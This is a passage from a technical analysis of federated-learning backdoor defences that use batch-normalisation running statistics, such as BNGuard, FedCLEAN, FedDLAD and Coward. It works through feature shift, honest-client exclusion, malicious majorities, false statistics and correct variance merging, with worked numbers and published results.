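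A small difference in equipment can change the running variance as much as a large share of foreign images. Suppose one hospital's scanner produces 27% more contrast, so every pixel is 1.27 times as far from the average grey. A first-layer filter adds up weighted pixels, so the variance of its outputs grows by a factor of 1.27² ≈ 1.61. Replacing 30% of the photographs with digits in the earlier example channel raised the variance by about the same amount, from 1 to 1.615. If the scanner's images are also brighter or darker, the running mean moves too, unless the filter's weights sum to zero.

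A server therefore can't tell the hospital from the poisoner using one channel, but it might be able to using the whole layer. Extra contrast multiplies the variance of every channel by about the same factor, while digits affect different channels by different amounts. The server could divide each client's running variances by their average across the layer, then compare the rescaled values between clients. BNGuard doesn't do this, and doing so wouldn't help with scanners that differ in sharpness, noise or colour.

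The Caltech and Bing test by Li and colleagues showed how easily batch statistics reveal where honest images came from. Other researchers use the same signal to decide which honest clients should learn from each other. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Adaptive Batchnorm for Healthcare*, measure how far apart two clients are. For one channel, their distance is:

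distance = √((mean₁ − mean₂)² + (√variance₁ − √variance₂)²)

The malicious client in the example channel, with mean −0.6 and variance 1.615, is 0.66 from an honest client with mean 0 and variance 1. The hospital with extra contrast is 0.27 away, or also 0.66 if its brightness moves the mean to −0.6. Lu and colleagues use such distances to give each client a personalised model that draws more on the clients closest to it. They report an accuracy gain of more than 10% on PAMAP2, a wearable-sensor dataset. Their method also keeps batch normalisation local, so the distances may not account for all of the gain.

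*pFedBBN* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with photographs altered by blur, noise and other distortions. Each client gives more weight to models from clients with similar batch-normalisation statistics. In this system, a large distance between two clients' statistics means they work on different kinds of image, but BNGuard would treat it as grounds for rejection.

Some differences in appearance are small. *FedL2P* (2023), a method that learns how to personalise each client's model, chose similar settings for clients with photographs and clients with paintings. None of these studies included malicious clients, so they don't show whether honest feature shift is typically larger or smaller than the shift from poisoned data.

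The clearest symptom of this failure is that the server rejects the same client round after round while the global model gets worse on that client's images. The digit test by Tan and colleagues shows what this could look like. The table compares main-task accuracy under plain averaging with accuracy under the direction-inspecting defence by Xu, Zhang and Hu:

| Source of the digits | Plain averaging | Direction-inspecting defence |
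|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 90.5% |
| USPS | 96.5% | 84.4% |
| Synthetic digits | 44.6% | 22.4% |
| SVHN | 89.1% | 34.8% |

Accuracy fell by 7 points on MNIST but by 54 on SVHN. The defence probably rejected many honest SVHN clients, though these figures don't include acceptance rates. The overall accuracy of 58% alone would not have shown the difference between datasets, so an operator should track accuracy and rejections separately for each site. *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes another backdoor defence, also describes the exclusion of honest clients as a common problem when clients' data differ.

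Several remedies are possible, all apparently untested with BNGuard:

- Each client could rescale its images to a standard brightness and contrast before training. This would remove simple scanner differences, but it would also remove part of the shift that foreign images cause.
- The server could compare hospitals only with others that use the same scanner. A group of two or three hospitals would be too small for a majority rule.
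- The server could compare each client with its own past. A scanner produces the same shift every round, so a sudden change would be more suspicious than a constant difference. This wouldn't catch a client that was malicious from the start.
- The server could give less weight to channels that normally vary between sites. *Vicinal Feature Statistics Augmentation for Federated 3D Medical Volume Segmentation* (2023) already measures this variation between medical institutes, for a different purpose. The detector would then be less sensitive to attacks that change those same channels.

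Hospitals may prefer to keep their running statistics private, which would rule out BNGuard. *Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets* (2020) recommends that pathology centres keep these statistics private but, unlike in FedBN, share the learned scale and shift.

### Rounds without an attacker

K-means with two groups normally returns two groups even if every client is honest. If it divides 20 honest clients into 12 and 8, BNGuard discards eight good updates. The excluded clients change from round to round if the split is mostly noise, but if it reflects a lasting difference between clients, the same eight may never contribute to the model.

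BNGuard's high acceptance rates for honest clients come from rounds with attackers, so they don't rule out the filter rejecting honest clients when there are no attackers. The split falls between the two groups when attackers are far from the honest clients, but somewhere among the honest clients when there are no attackers.

*FedCLEAN* (Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025) measures the same kind of failure in a different filter, *FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024). FedCAM gives each client an anomaly score and rejects every client whose score is above the average. Suppose 35 honest clients score about 1 and 15 attackers score 10. The average is about 3.7, so the filter rejects only the attackers. Without the attackers, the average is about 1, and the filter rejects roughly half the honest clients. In four tests without attackers, FedCAM rejected between 47% and 49%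 of honest clients.

Losing these honest clients hardly affected accuracy, which stayed within 1.1 points of the unfiltered model's. But the tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where many clients hold similar images and can make up for a rejected one. A hospital with the only examples of a rare disease would be much harder to replace. The comparison is also noisy. FedCLEAN, the replacement filter that Ben Ghali and colleagues propose, rejected only 0.12% of honest clients in one of these tests and still finished 3.5 points below the unfiltered model. They attribute such gaps to the random division of images among clients.

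To avoid the problem, a server can test whether two groups exist before it rejects anyone. One way is to calculate what share of the total squared distance disappears when k-means makes the split. For a single number that follows a bell curve, cutting the clients in half removes about 64% of the total, even though there is really only one group. If 4 of 20 clients are attackers and lie 10 standard deviations from the rest, separating them removes much more:

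3.2 × 10² / (20 + 3.2 × 10²) = 320 / 340 ≈ 94%

At five standard deviations, the share is 80%. To choose a cut-off, the operator could simulate thousands of rounds, each with 20 honest clients drawn from one bell curve, and find the share that only 1% of rounds exceed. BNGuard uses four numbers, which would lower the shares, so the simulation would need four too. The operator could instead use real rounds, if any are known to be attack-free.

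FedCLEAN uses a simpler rule based on the gaps between anomaly scores. The server sorts the clients by score and accepts them from the lowest up, until the next score is higher by at least 30% of the whole range. It rejects every client above that gap. For scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 5.0 and 5.2, the range is 4.2 and the threshold is 1.26. The server accepts the first five clients and rejects the last two, because the gap between 1.5 and 5.0 is 3.5. In the four tests without attackers, this rule rejected at most 0.68% of honest clients.

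Those tests had 50 clients per round, and the rule would work much worse with few clients. If honest scores are spread uniformly at random over their range, the chance of a step larger than 30% of that range is about 3% with 20 clients, 50% with 10 and 99% with 5. A federation of ten hospitals would therefore need a larger permitted step. A single extreme score also causes trouble, because it stretches the range and can make the permitted step large enough to admit less extreme attackers.

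Neither test solves feature shift. If 12 hospitals use one brand of scanner and 8 use another, there really are two groups, and the server will still reject the 8 honest clients in the smaller one.

### Letting rejected clients back in

The server can also reconsider clients it has rejected. *FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) calls the loss of honest contributions "benign exclusion" and adds a step to reverse it. The defence first uses an outlier detector to divide clients into trusted and untrusted groups, based on the angles between their models. It then checks each weight separately, and if a client's change to that weight falls far outside the range of the middle half of clients, the server reverses the sign of the change.

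The next step, called Pardon, readmits some of the untrusted updates. The server averages the trusted updates to make a reference, then measures the cosine similarity between this reference and each untrusted update. The similarity is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server readmits up to n of the untrusted updates with the highest positive similarities. If it trusted 12 clients and readmitted 5, the readmitted group would count for 5/17 of the final average.

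Ding and colleagues tested this with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and patch triggers. They added the parts one at a time. Each cell gives main-task accuracy followed by attack success on non-IID data:

| Parts in use | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 87.0% / 96.3% | 88.6% / 85.6% | 73.3% / 50.0% |
| Detector and sign reversal | 86.7% / 1.8% | 89.3% / 1.8% | 74.4% / 8.2% |
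| All three, including Pardon | 87.7% / 3.5% | 90.4% / 0.5% | 76.2% / 4.7% |

Pardon raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average and didn't consistently help the attacker. The sign reversal provided most of the security and had already altered the readmitted updates, so these results don't show that readmission would be safe without it. The paper doesn't report how many of the readmitted clients were honest.

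Adding Pardon to BNGuard could undo BNGuard's main advantage. Pardon's direction-based test might well readmit a SoDa update that BNGuard had rejected for its running statistics, because SoDa disguises the update's direction. Reconsidering the clients BNGuard rejects would require different evidence, such as an audit of the hospital's equipment.

### Rounds with a malicious majority

The server can lose its honest majority through an unlucky draw. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 at random. It will pick 8 malicious clients on average, with a standard deviation of:

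√(20 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 80/99) ≈ 1.97

The factor 80/99 accounts for sampling clients without replacement. In the normal approximation, "at least 10" means above 9.5, which is 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. The probability is therefore about 22%, which matches the exact calculation. Over 100 rounds, attackers would make up at least half of the selected clients in about 22 rounds, of which roughly 12 would be ties and 10 would have a malicious majority.

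Better statistics can't help when most clients are malicious. If 11 of the 20 clients are malicious and k-means separates them perfectly, BNGuard discards all nine honest updates and builds the new global model entirely from malicious ones. Later honest rounds may weaken a backdoor, but Ben Ghali and colleagues warn that one successful round of an untargeted attack is often enough to ruin a model.

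With 30 malicious clients instead of 40, the chance is only about 3%. Such large shares of malicious clients seem unlikely among hospitals that know one another. They are more plausible in an open system, where an attacker can add fake clients. Xu and colleagues include this possibility in their threat model.

The operator can reduce the risk by selecting more clients. If it selects 50 of the 100 clients in each round, the chance that at least half are malicious falls from 22% to about 3%. The server could also skip any round in which the two groups are nearly equal in size. If clustering is perfect and the server skips splits of 11 to 9 or closer, it will act on a malicious majority in about 4% of rounds but discard 36% of all rounds.

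Keeping a record of past statistics would waste less training. When attackers become the majority, the larger group's statistics should jump from their usual values to the attackers' values, then jump back when honest clients regain the majority. A server could compare each group with the median of the groups it accepted over many earlier rounds and keep the closer one, even if it is smaller. Those rounds would have to be fairly recent, because running statistics drift as the network learns. This change to BNGuard would need its own tests.

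### Attacks that leave little trace in the first layer

Small patches and wrong labels can have little effect on the first layer's running statistics, but BNGuard may still reject several clients per round, which can give the operator a false sense of security. If the server keeps 12 of 20 clients and its selection is unrelated to the attack, it keeps on average 60% of both the malicious and the honest clients. With four attackers, an average of 2.4 are accepted and their share of the averaged update remains 20%, so the filter has removed useful data without reducing the attackers' influence.

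Ordinary accuracy tests can reveal wrong labels but usually not a backdoor. Tan and colleagues tested the two parts of a patch attack separately, using plain averaging and clients with images from different sources. When attackers changed labels without adding triggers, main-task accuracy fell from 82% to 76% on digits and from 86% to 75% on PACS, a dataset of pictures in several styles. When they also added triggers, accuracy stayed close to normal and the backdoor worked at least 99% of the time.

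A server that expects patches therefore needs a second detector that examines the weights or the model's behaviour. FedDLAD's low attack success rates against patches suggest that individual weights contain useful evidence. *FedSurrogate* looks for the layers in which clients' updates diverge most in direction, because backdoors tend to concentrate in a few layers and comparing whole models dilutes them. BNGuard could run alongside either method to catch attacks that use whole foreign images. However, if the server rejects every client that any detector flags, it will also reject more honest clients.

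### False statistics

Clients send their own running statistics, and federated averaging doesn't verify that these came from the images the client trained on. A malicious client could report false values that look ordinary, and BNGuard would then have no basis for rejecting it. The published tests didn't cover this case.

Honest clients can also send wrong values because of a software fault or a different setting for β. Guerraoui and colleagues consider both erroneous and hostile statistics, and limit the damage by taking the median or trimmed mean of clients' values. This can protect the global statistics without identifying which clients sent false ones.

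A server can identify malicious clients without relying on their reports by running its own images through each client's model and examining the activations, the numbers that the layers produce. FedCAM and FedCLEAN both do this. They call the server's images a "trigger set", but these are ordinary reference images with no backdoor trigger.

In FedCAM, the server trains its own copy of the network on 100 labelled images before federated training begins, saving the activations of one layer after each pass. It then uses these activations to train an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

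In each round, the server feeds the same 100 images to every client's model. It finds the geometric median of the clients' activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and subtracts it from each client's activations. It then passes the differences and the image labels to the autoencoder and rejects clients with above-average errors.

Bellafqira and colleagues tested FedCAM on MNIST with 1,000 clients, of which the server selected 50 per round. Every client had a similar mix of digits, and either 10% or 30% were malicious. Under three untargeted attacks, FedCAM kept accuracy close to the attack-free level. It also stopped a backdoor that made the model read an 8 as a 3 when the image contained a white square. The square covered 13% of the image (10 by 10 pixels out of 28 by 28), so this result doesn't show that FedCAM can detect a 3-by-3 patch.

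FedCAM worked less well when Ben Ghali and colleagues gave clients different mixes of classes and different amounts of data. Against attackers who reversed the signs of their updates, it accepted just over half the malicious clients and rejected nearly half the honest ones. Accuracy fell to 10–11%, about what guessing would achieve.

FedCLEAN uses 250 reference images and replaces the average-score cut-off with the gap rule. It also trains the autoencoder without the activations from the first ten passes, because they are noisy and unlike later ones. With 30% of clients malicious, it rejected every malicious update and no honest ones in all 16 combinations of dataset, data division and attack. This is a strong result against untargeted attacks, but the tests included no backdoors. Ben Ghali and colleagues argue that backdoors are very hard to plant when clients' data differ, yet SoDa repeatedly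 succeeded on label-skewed data.

### What reference images can't prove

The server can run reference images through a client's model to see how it processes them, but this doesn't reveal what data the client trained on. Suppose the server passes its images through the client's first layer and measures a variance of 1.0 in some channel, while the client reported 1.6. The client may have trained on unrelated images, used a different scanner or reported a false value. Even if the client had reported a matching 1.0, the server couldn't confirm that the report was true.

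A clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor, because the reference images contain no trigger. FedCAM's test suggests that a backdoor can sometimes disturb the activations even without the trigger, but neither filter has been tested against SoDa.

Engineers also have to choose whether the check uses the client's reported batch-normalisation statistics or the global model's. If it uses the client's, badly false statistics could produce strange activations in later layers. Using the global model's statistics makes the result depend only on the client's weights and other learned parameters. Running the check both ways could show where an anomaly comes from. FedCAM's results don't help with this choice because its test network had only three fully connected layers and no batch normalisation.

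The reference images must also resemble the clients' data. Feeding the same images to every model should reduce the direct effect of different scanners, but each scanner still affects the weights of its hospital's model. FedCLEAN's tests covered only label skew and different amounts of data. Ben Ghali and colleagues note that feature shift is hard to simulate unless a dataset comes with natural divisions.

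FLTrust, an older defence, trains on a small dataset held by the server and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to the server's own. Ding and colleagues point out that this stops working when the server's data differ substantially from the clients'. In Tan and colleagues' test with digit images from four sources, FLTrust's accuracy averaged 12% and the attack success rate was 100%, which is consistent with the model assigning nearly every image to the attacker's chosen class.

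## Combining the running statistics of the accepted clients

After the filter chooses which clients to accept, the server must merge their running statistics into one mean and one variance per channel. Xu and colleagues give no separate rule for this. BNGuard averages the accepted updates with equal weight, so if the updates include running statistics, the server averages these the same way, which works for the means but not for the variances.

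### Why averaged variances are too small

Take two equally large clients whose values in some channel both have variance 1. One client's mean is −1 and the other's is +1. Averaging gives a mean of 0, which is correct, and a variance of 1, which is too small. The squared values average 1 + 1² = 2 at each client, and the pooled mean is 0, so the pooled variance is 2. For any number of equally large clients:

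pooled variance = average variance + average of (client mean − overall mean)²

This is the earlier mixture formula with clients in place of image sources. Plain averaging leaves out the last term, the variance of the client means, so it can only make the variance too small. For two clients that each have a variance of 1, the missing term is a negligible 0.01 if their means are −0.1 and +0.1. If their means are −1 and +1, the layer divides by √1 instead of √2 at inference, and its normalised values spread 41% too widely.

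Guerraoui and colleagues give an extreme example with two-dimensional points. Each of ten clients holds one class, the class centres are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10, and the points in each class have variance 1 in both directions. The average of the clients' variances is therefore 1, but the pooled variance in each direction is 1 + 10²/2 = 51. A layer that normalises with the average variance produces values about seven times too large.

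They also trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. When at least 30% of each client's images came from a random mix of classes, ordinary federated batch normalisation did about as well as central training. When the clients shared no classes at all, its accuracy fell to about 17%, compared with 80% for central training. The bias in the variance causes only part of this loss. Each client also subtracts its own mean during training. In the circle example, this moves all ten classes to the same place and makes them impossible to tell apart.

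FixBN, proposed in *Making Batch Normalization Great in Federated Deep Learning* (Zhong, Chen and Chao, 2023), avoids that second problem. Clients first train with ordinary batch normalisation. Later they replace the batch statistics with the server's merged mean and variance, which stay fixed, so every client applies the same normalisation. In the test with no shared classes, FixBN reached 75%, but it did badly for the first 1,500 of 3,000 steps, while it still worked like ordinary batch normalisation. The variance it freezes is also still biased. Zhong, Chen and Chao also found that batch normalisation beats group normalisation in many federated settings, except when clients communicate very often or have extremely different data.

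### The correction in Federated BatchNorm

Guerraoui and colleagues' own method, Federated BatchNorm, fixes the variance as well. In each round:

1. The server sends every client the same running mean and variance.
2. Each client normalises its batch with these shared values, then uses the batch's own mean and variance to update its copy of the running statistics.
3. The server averages the clients' running means.
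4. It averages their running variances and adds the missing term, computed from the differences between the running means.

Step 4 needs one adjustment, because a client's running mean moves only a fraction β of the way towards its batch mean. Suppose β = 0.1, the shared mean is 0 and the shared variance is 2, which is correct for the two clients above. After one batch each, their running means are −0.1 and +0.1, and both running variances are 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The average squared difference between the running means and their average is 0.01. The server divides this by β:

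new variance = 1.9 + 0.01 / 0.1 = 2.0

Without the added term, the variance would fall to 1.9, then 1.81, and eventually settle at 1. The full formula has another factor that is almost exactly 1 for large batches. With the added term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 80% even when clients shared no classes, the same as in central training.

The match with central training is exact only if all clients use the same weights for every batch. This condition held in the tests because clients took one training step per round. Federated averaging usually involves dozens of steps, and then dividing by β is wrong. After k batches, the running means have moved a fraction 1 − 0.9^k of the full distance, so the server should divide by that fraction, which is practically 1 after 78 batches. A server that still divided by 0.1 would calculate a variance of 1 + 1 / 0.1 = 11 for the two clients, when the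 correct value is 2.

Even with the right divisor, the combined statistics only approximate those of the averaged network after long local training. Each client recorded its statistics with its own weights, and averaging those weights produces a different network. The mismatch should grow with the amount of local training.

The way the server computes the variance can also affect its accuracy. A common shortcut averages the squared values and subtracts the square of the mean. *Power Transform Revisited* (2025), which deals with a different calculation on federated data, shows that this shortcut is numerically unstable and that merging clients' variances in pairs is safer. In its example, the mean is 10,000 and the spread is tiny. The squares are about 100 million, where standard 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so rounding wipes out the variance. Few channels have values like that,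 but the formula that uses differences between means avoids the problem without extra computation.

*Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also estimates unbiased global statistics, and lets each client learn how to mix them with those of its current batch. The signal that BNGuard uses should remain under both this method and Federated BatchNorm, provided that clients still record and send their own statistics. This is because the values that reach the first batch normalisation layer depend on the images and the first filters, and the layer records their statistics before normalising them. But if clients train on only one batch per round, the server would first have to remove the old value from the running statistics, using the correction formula given earlier.

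### Using the median to limit false statistics

The correct variance formula doesn't protect against false client statistics, and it can make their effect worse. Suppose 15 of 16 equally weighted accepted clients report a mean of 0 and the other falsely reports 100. Plain averaging of the variances would ignore the false mean. The correct formula adds a term for the differences between client means, which raises the combined variance by 1/16 × 15/16 × 100² ≈ 586.

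Guerraoui and colleagues tested a milder attack, in which three of ten clients reversed the sign of the means they sent. With ordinary batch normalisation and plain averaging, the model's accuracy stayed near 10%, no better than guessing. With Federated BatchNorm and no defence, accuracy rose to almost 70% and then fell.

The server can defend against attacks by taking the median of each statistic across clients instead of the average. With the median, Federated BatchNorm was almost exactly as accurate under attack as it was without one. Ordinary batch normalisation also recovered its attack-free accuracy, but that was only about 30% in the less extreme of the two settings shown, so the median could not make up for the method's other faults. The median also restored Federated BatchNorm's accuracy under two stronger attacks.

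A median limits an attacker's influence without removing it. Suppose seven honest clients have running means of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.7, and three attackers send −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The honest clients' average is 0.4. The average of all ten is 0.16 and the median is 0.25, which is closer to 0.4 but still too low. The more honest clients differ, the further attackers can pull the median.

The median also fails to reflect honest minorities. If 12 hospitals have a mean of 0 in some channel and four have a mean of 2, the median is 0. Taking the median of the squared differences as well would give 0 instead of their true average of 0.75, which would bring back the variance bias. An operator with sites like these might prefer a trimmed mean that discards only one or two values at each end.

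More importantly, taking the median of the statistics doesn't identify malicious clients. Suppose a malicious client trains on digits and sends its true running statistics. The median keeps them from moving the global mean and variance very far, but the server still averages in the client's weights, which contain the backdoor. BNGuard instead discards the whole update because its statistics are unusual. A server can do both, first filtering out clients and then using the median to limit the effect of any missed clients on the global statistics.

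### Defences that treat statistics as weights

Many general defences turn each update into one long list of numbers, then measure its size or direction, shrink it or add noise. If that list includes running statistics, the defence can malfunction. Lian and colleagues discovered this when their first implementation passed the running statistics through the defences along with the weights, which broke the CIFAR-10 runs. All 20 runs that used FLAME with a ResNet-18 stopped after six to eight rounds because the model's outputs were no longer finite. When they replayed a run with clipping and noise on VGG-11, another image network, they found negative running variances after 14 rounds.

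Clipping scales down any update whose overall size exceeds a limit, so large changes in the running statistics can shrink the weight changes too. Suppose the weight changes in an update have a combined size of 4, the changes in its running statistics have a combined size of 20, and the limit is 4.8. The total size is √(4² + 20²) ≈ 20.4, so the server multiplies the whole update by 0.235. The weight changes lose more than three quarters of their size, although they would have been under the limit on their own. PyTorch's batch count, which may rise by dozens in a round, could cause the same problem if a programmer forgets to exclude it.

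Adding noise to a running variance is more dangerous than adding it to a weight. A weight can be positive or negative, so a small random change usually does little harm. A variance can't be negative, and the layer divides by the square root of the variance plus ε. Gaussian noise has no lower limit, so it can push a small variance below zero. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is added to a channel whose variance is 0.002, the result is negative about 2% of the time. With 100 such channels, the chance that at least one turns negative is about 90%. If a variance falls below −ε, the square root has no real value and the program returns "not a number", which spreads to every later calculation that uses it.

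FLAME adds noise in proportion to the median size of the updates, so large changes in the running statistics would also increase the noise added to the rest of the model. That may explain why those runs failed so quickly.

Replacing negative variances with zero prevents the crash but still leaves the model damaged, because with PyTorch's default ε of 0.00001, a layer with a stored variance of 0 multiplies its input by about 316. Clipping alone can't make a variance negative, because it only moves the new value closer to the old one, but reversing an update can. RLR and FedDLAD both reverse some changes that they treat as suspicious. If the global variance is 1 and the clients' average is 2.5, reversing the change of +1.5 gives −0.5.

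Lian and colleagues corrected the problem by leaving the running statistics out of every defence calculation and averaging them over the accepted clients. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 defence runs with a ResNet-18. The attackers were four of 100 clients, of which the server selected ten per round, and they used a patch trigger. These are the corrected results when all four used the complete trigger:

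| Defence | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate | Malicious acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| FLTrust | 86.5% | 20.6% | 63.5% |
| FLAME | 81.5% | 27.7% | 21.8% |
| Clipping and noise | 86.6% | 71.5% | 100% |

The correction prevented crashes and also changed the security results. FLTrust accepted about 26% of malicious updates in the faulty runs and about 60% in the corrected ones, so the error had made it look much stricter than it was. The correction also raised attack success under FLTrust and lowered it under Multi-Krum. Other published tests of these defences on networks with batch normalisation could contain the same mistake, and readers usually can't tell without the code.

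Even after the correction, noise on the weights lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points at a standard deviation of 0.001 and by 16.1 points at 0.005. The researchers chose 0.0005, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 points but, as the table shows, did little against the backdoor.

Leaving the running statistics out of these defences also means that a client whose weights look ordinary could send any mean and variance, and plain averaging would include them. The statistics therefore need their own protection, such as BNGuard or a median.

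### Testing client models on foreign images

Running statistics can also distort tests of how client models respond to out-of-distribution (OOD) images, such as the test in Li and Dai's *BackdoorIndicator* (2024). Before each round, the server trains the global model on some OOD images with randomly chosen labels, which the paper calls the indicator task. An honest client's training tends to erase what the model learned about these images. Backdoor training tends to preserve it for images labelled with the attacker's target class, because the backdoor also trains the model to assign unusual inputs to that class. The server then looks for client models that still perform well on the indicator task.

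Li and Dai first saw this effect in a single centrally trained network. They planted a backdoor triggered by cars in front of striped walls, then a second with the same target class, triggered by a pixel pattern. The first backdoor seemed to fade whether or not they planted the second, but the running statistics had changed in the meantime. When they restored the statistics from just before the second backdoor, they found that the first had survived much better when they had planted the second than when they had not.

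In the earlier example channel, suppose the server's OOD images have mean −2 and variance 0.25, and the model learns them while the layer normalises with those values. Later layers then receive values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the layer instead normalises with an honest client's running mean of 0 and running variance of 1, the same images produce values with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5. The model may then fail the test because its later layers receive unfamiliar values, even if its weights still contain the indicator task.

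BackdoorIndicator removes this effect by swapping statistics twice:

1. The server saves the global model's running statistics, trains the indicator task and saves the new statistics that this produces.
2. It puts the original statistics back before sending the model to clients, so that the OOD images do less harm to ordinary accuracy.
3. When the clients return their models, it replaces their running statistics with the saved indicator statistics.
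4. It measures each model's accuracy on the indicator images for each assigned label, and rejects the client if the highest of these exceeds a threshold.

The third step would erase the evidence that BNGuard uses, so a server running both needs to copy the clients' statistics first.

Li and Dai tested the method on CIFAR-10 with one attacker, ten clients per round and strongly skewed data. Across 48 combinations of training method, trigger and starting round, it caught between 17% and 99% of malicious updates. At the end of the attack, the backdoor never worked more than about 34% of the time. However, the method had a high rate of false alarms, rejecting between 15% and 41% of honest updates.

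Swapping the statistics doesn't solve that problem. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision-based Watermark for Detecting Backdoor Manipulation in Federated Learning*, trace many of the false alarms to what they call OOD prediction bias. A neural network has to assign images unlike its training data to some class, and it often assigns most of them to the same one with high confidence. If an honest client's model assigns nearly all the server's images to "truck", its accuracy on the images the server labelled "truck" will be close to 100%, and it will appear to have preserved the indicator task. Some honest clients came close to the 95% threshold or passed it even when the server had planted nothing. Planting random labels made the bias stronger and less stable from round to round.

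Their method, Coward, reverses the test. The server gives each type of OOD image a fixed label, then adds its own trigger to a fifth of the images and labels those as a single class. This acts as a watermark. A later backdoor with a different target class tends to destroy the watermark, while honest training weakens it only slightly. The server rejects clients whose models assign fewer than 5% of the watermarked images to the chosen class. A client biased towards that class now looks more honest, so the bias causes fewer false alarms. Coward swaps the running statistics in the same way as BackdoorIndicator.

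In nine tests with one attacker, on three datasets and three levels of label skew, the results were:

| Method | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIndicator | 76–99% | 23–58% |
| Coward | 98–100% | 1.6–9.6% |

This is a large improvement, but Coward can miss a backdoor with the same target class as the watermark, because such a backdoor can preserve the watermark. When the attacker made a new guess at the watermark's class each round and planted a similar watermark, Coward's detection rate fell from 100% to 62.5%. Even then, the global model followed the backdoor only 23% of the time, partly because the imitation watermark interfered with the backdoor. Honest clients' models can also lose the watermark when their data is very skewed, which causes false alarms. Raising the threshold from 5% to 20% increased false alarms from 2.6% to 13.9%.

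### An order of operations

A server that uses running statistics for detection can avoid most of these mistakes by following the same order of steps in each round. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. **Read.** Copy every client's running means, running variances and batch counts before any defence changes the models. Reject clients that send negative variances or values that aren't finite, since correct training never produces a negative variance.
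2. **Decide.** Apply BNGuard or another statistical test to the copied values. Give size, direction and clipping defences only the learned parameters. Run tests on OOD images on separate copies of the models, with the statistics swapped. Then accept or reject each client as a whole, so that the merged statistics come from the same clients as the merged weights.
3. **Merge.** Average the accepted weights. Merge the running means with an average, or with a median if false reports are a concern, and include the differences between client means in the variance. Don't add noise to the variances or reverse their changes.
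4. **Check.** Confirm that every merged variance is finite and positive, and look for sudden jumps from the previous round. If the server has test images, run the new global model on them in inference mode, because training mode would hide a bad stored value. If the model fails, keep the previous one and skip the round.
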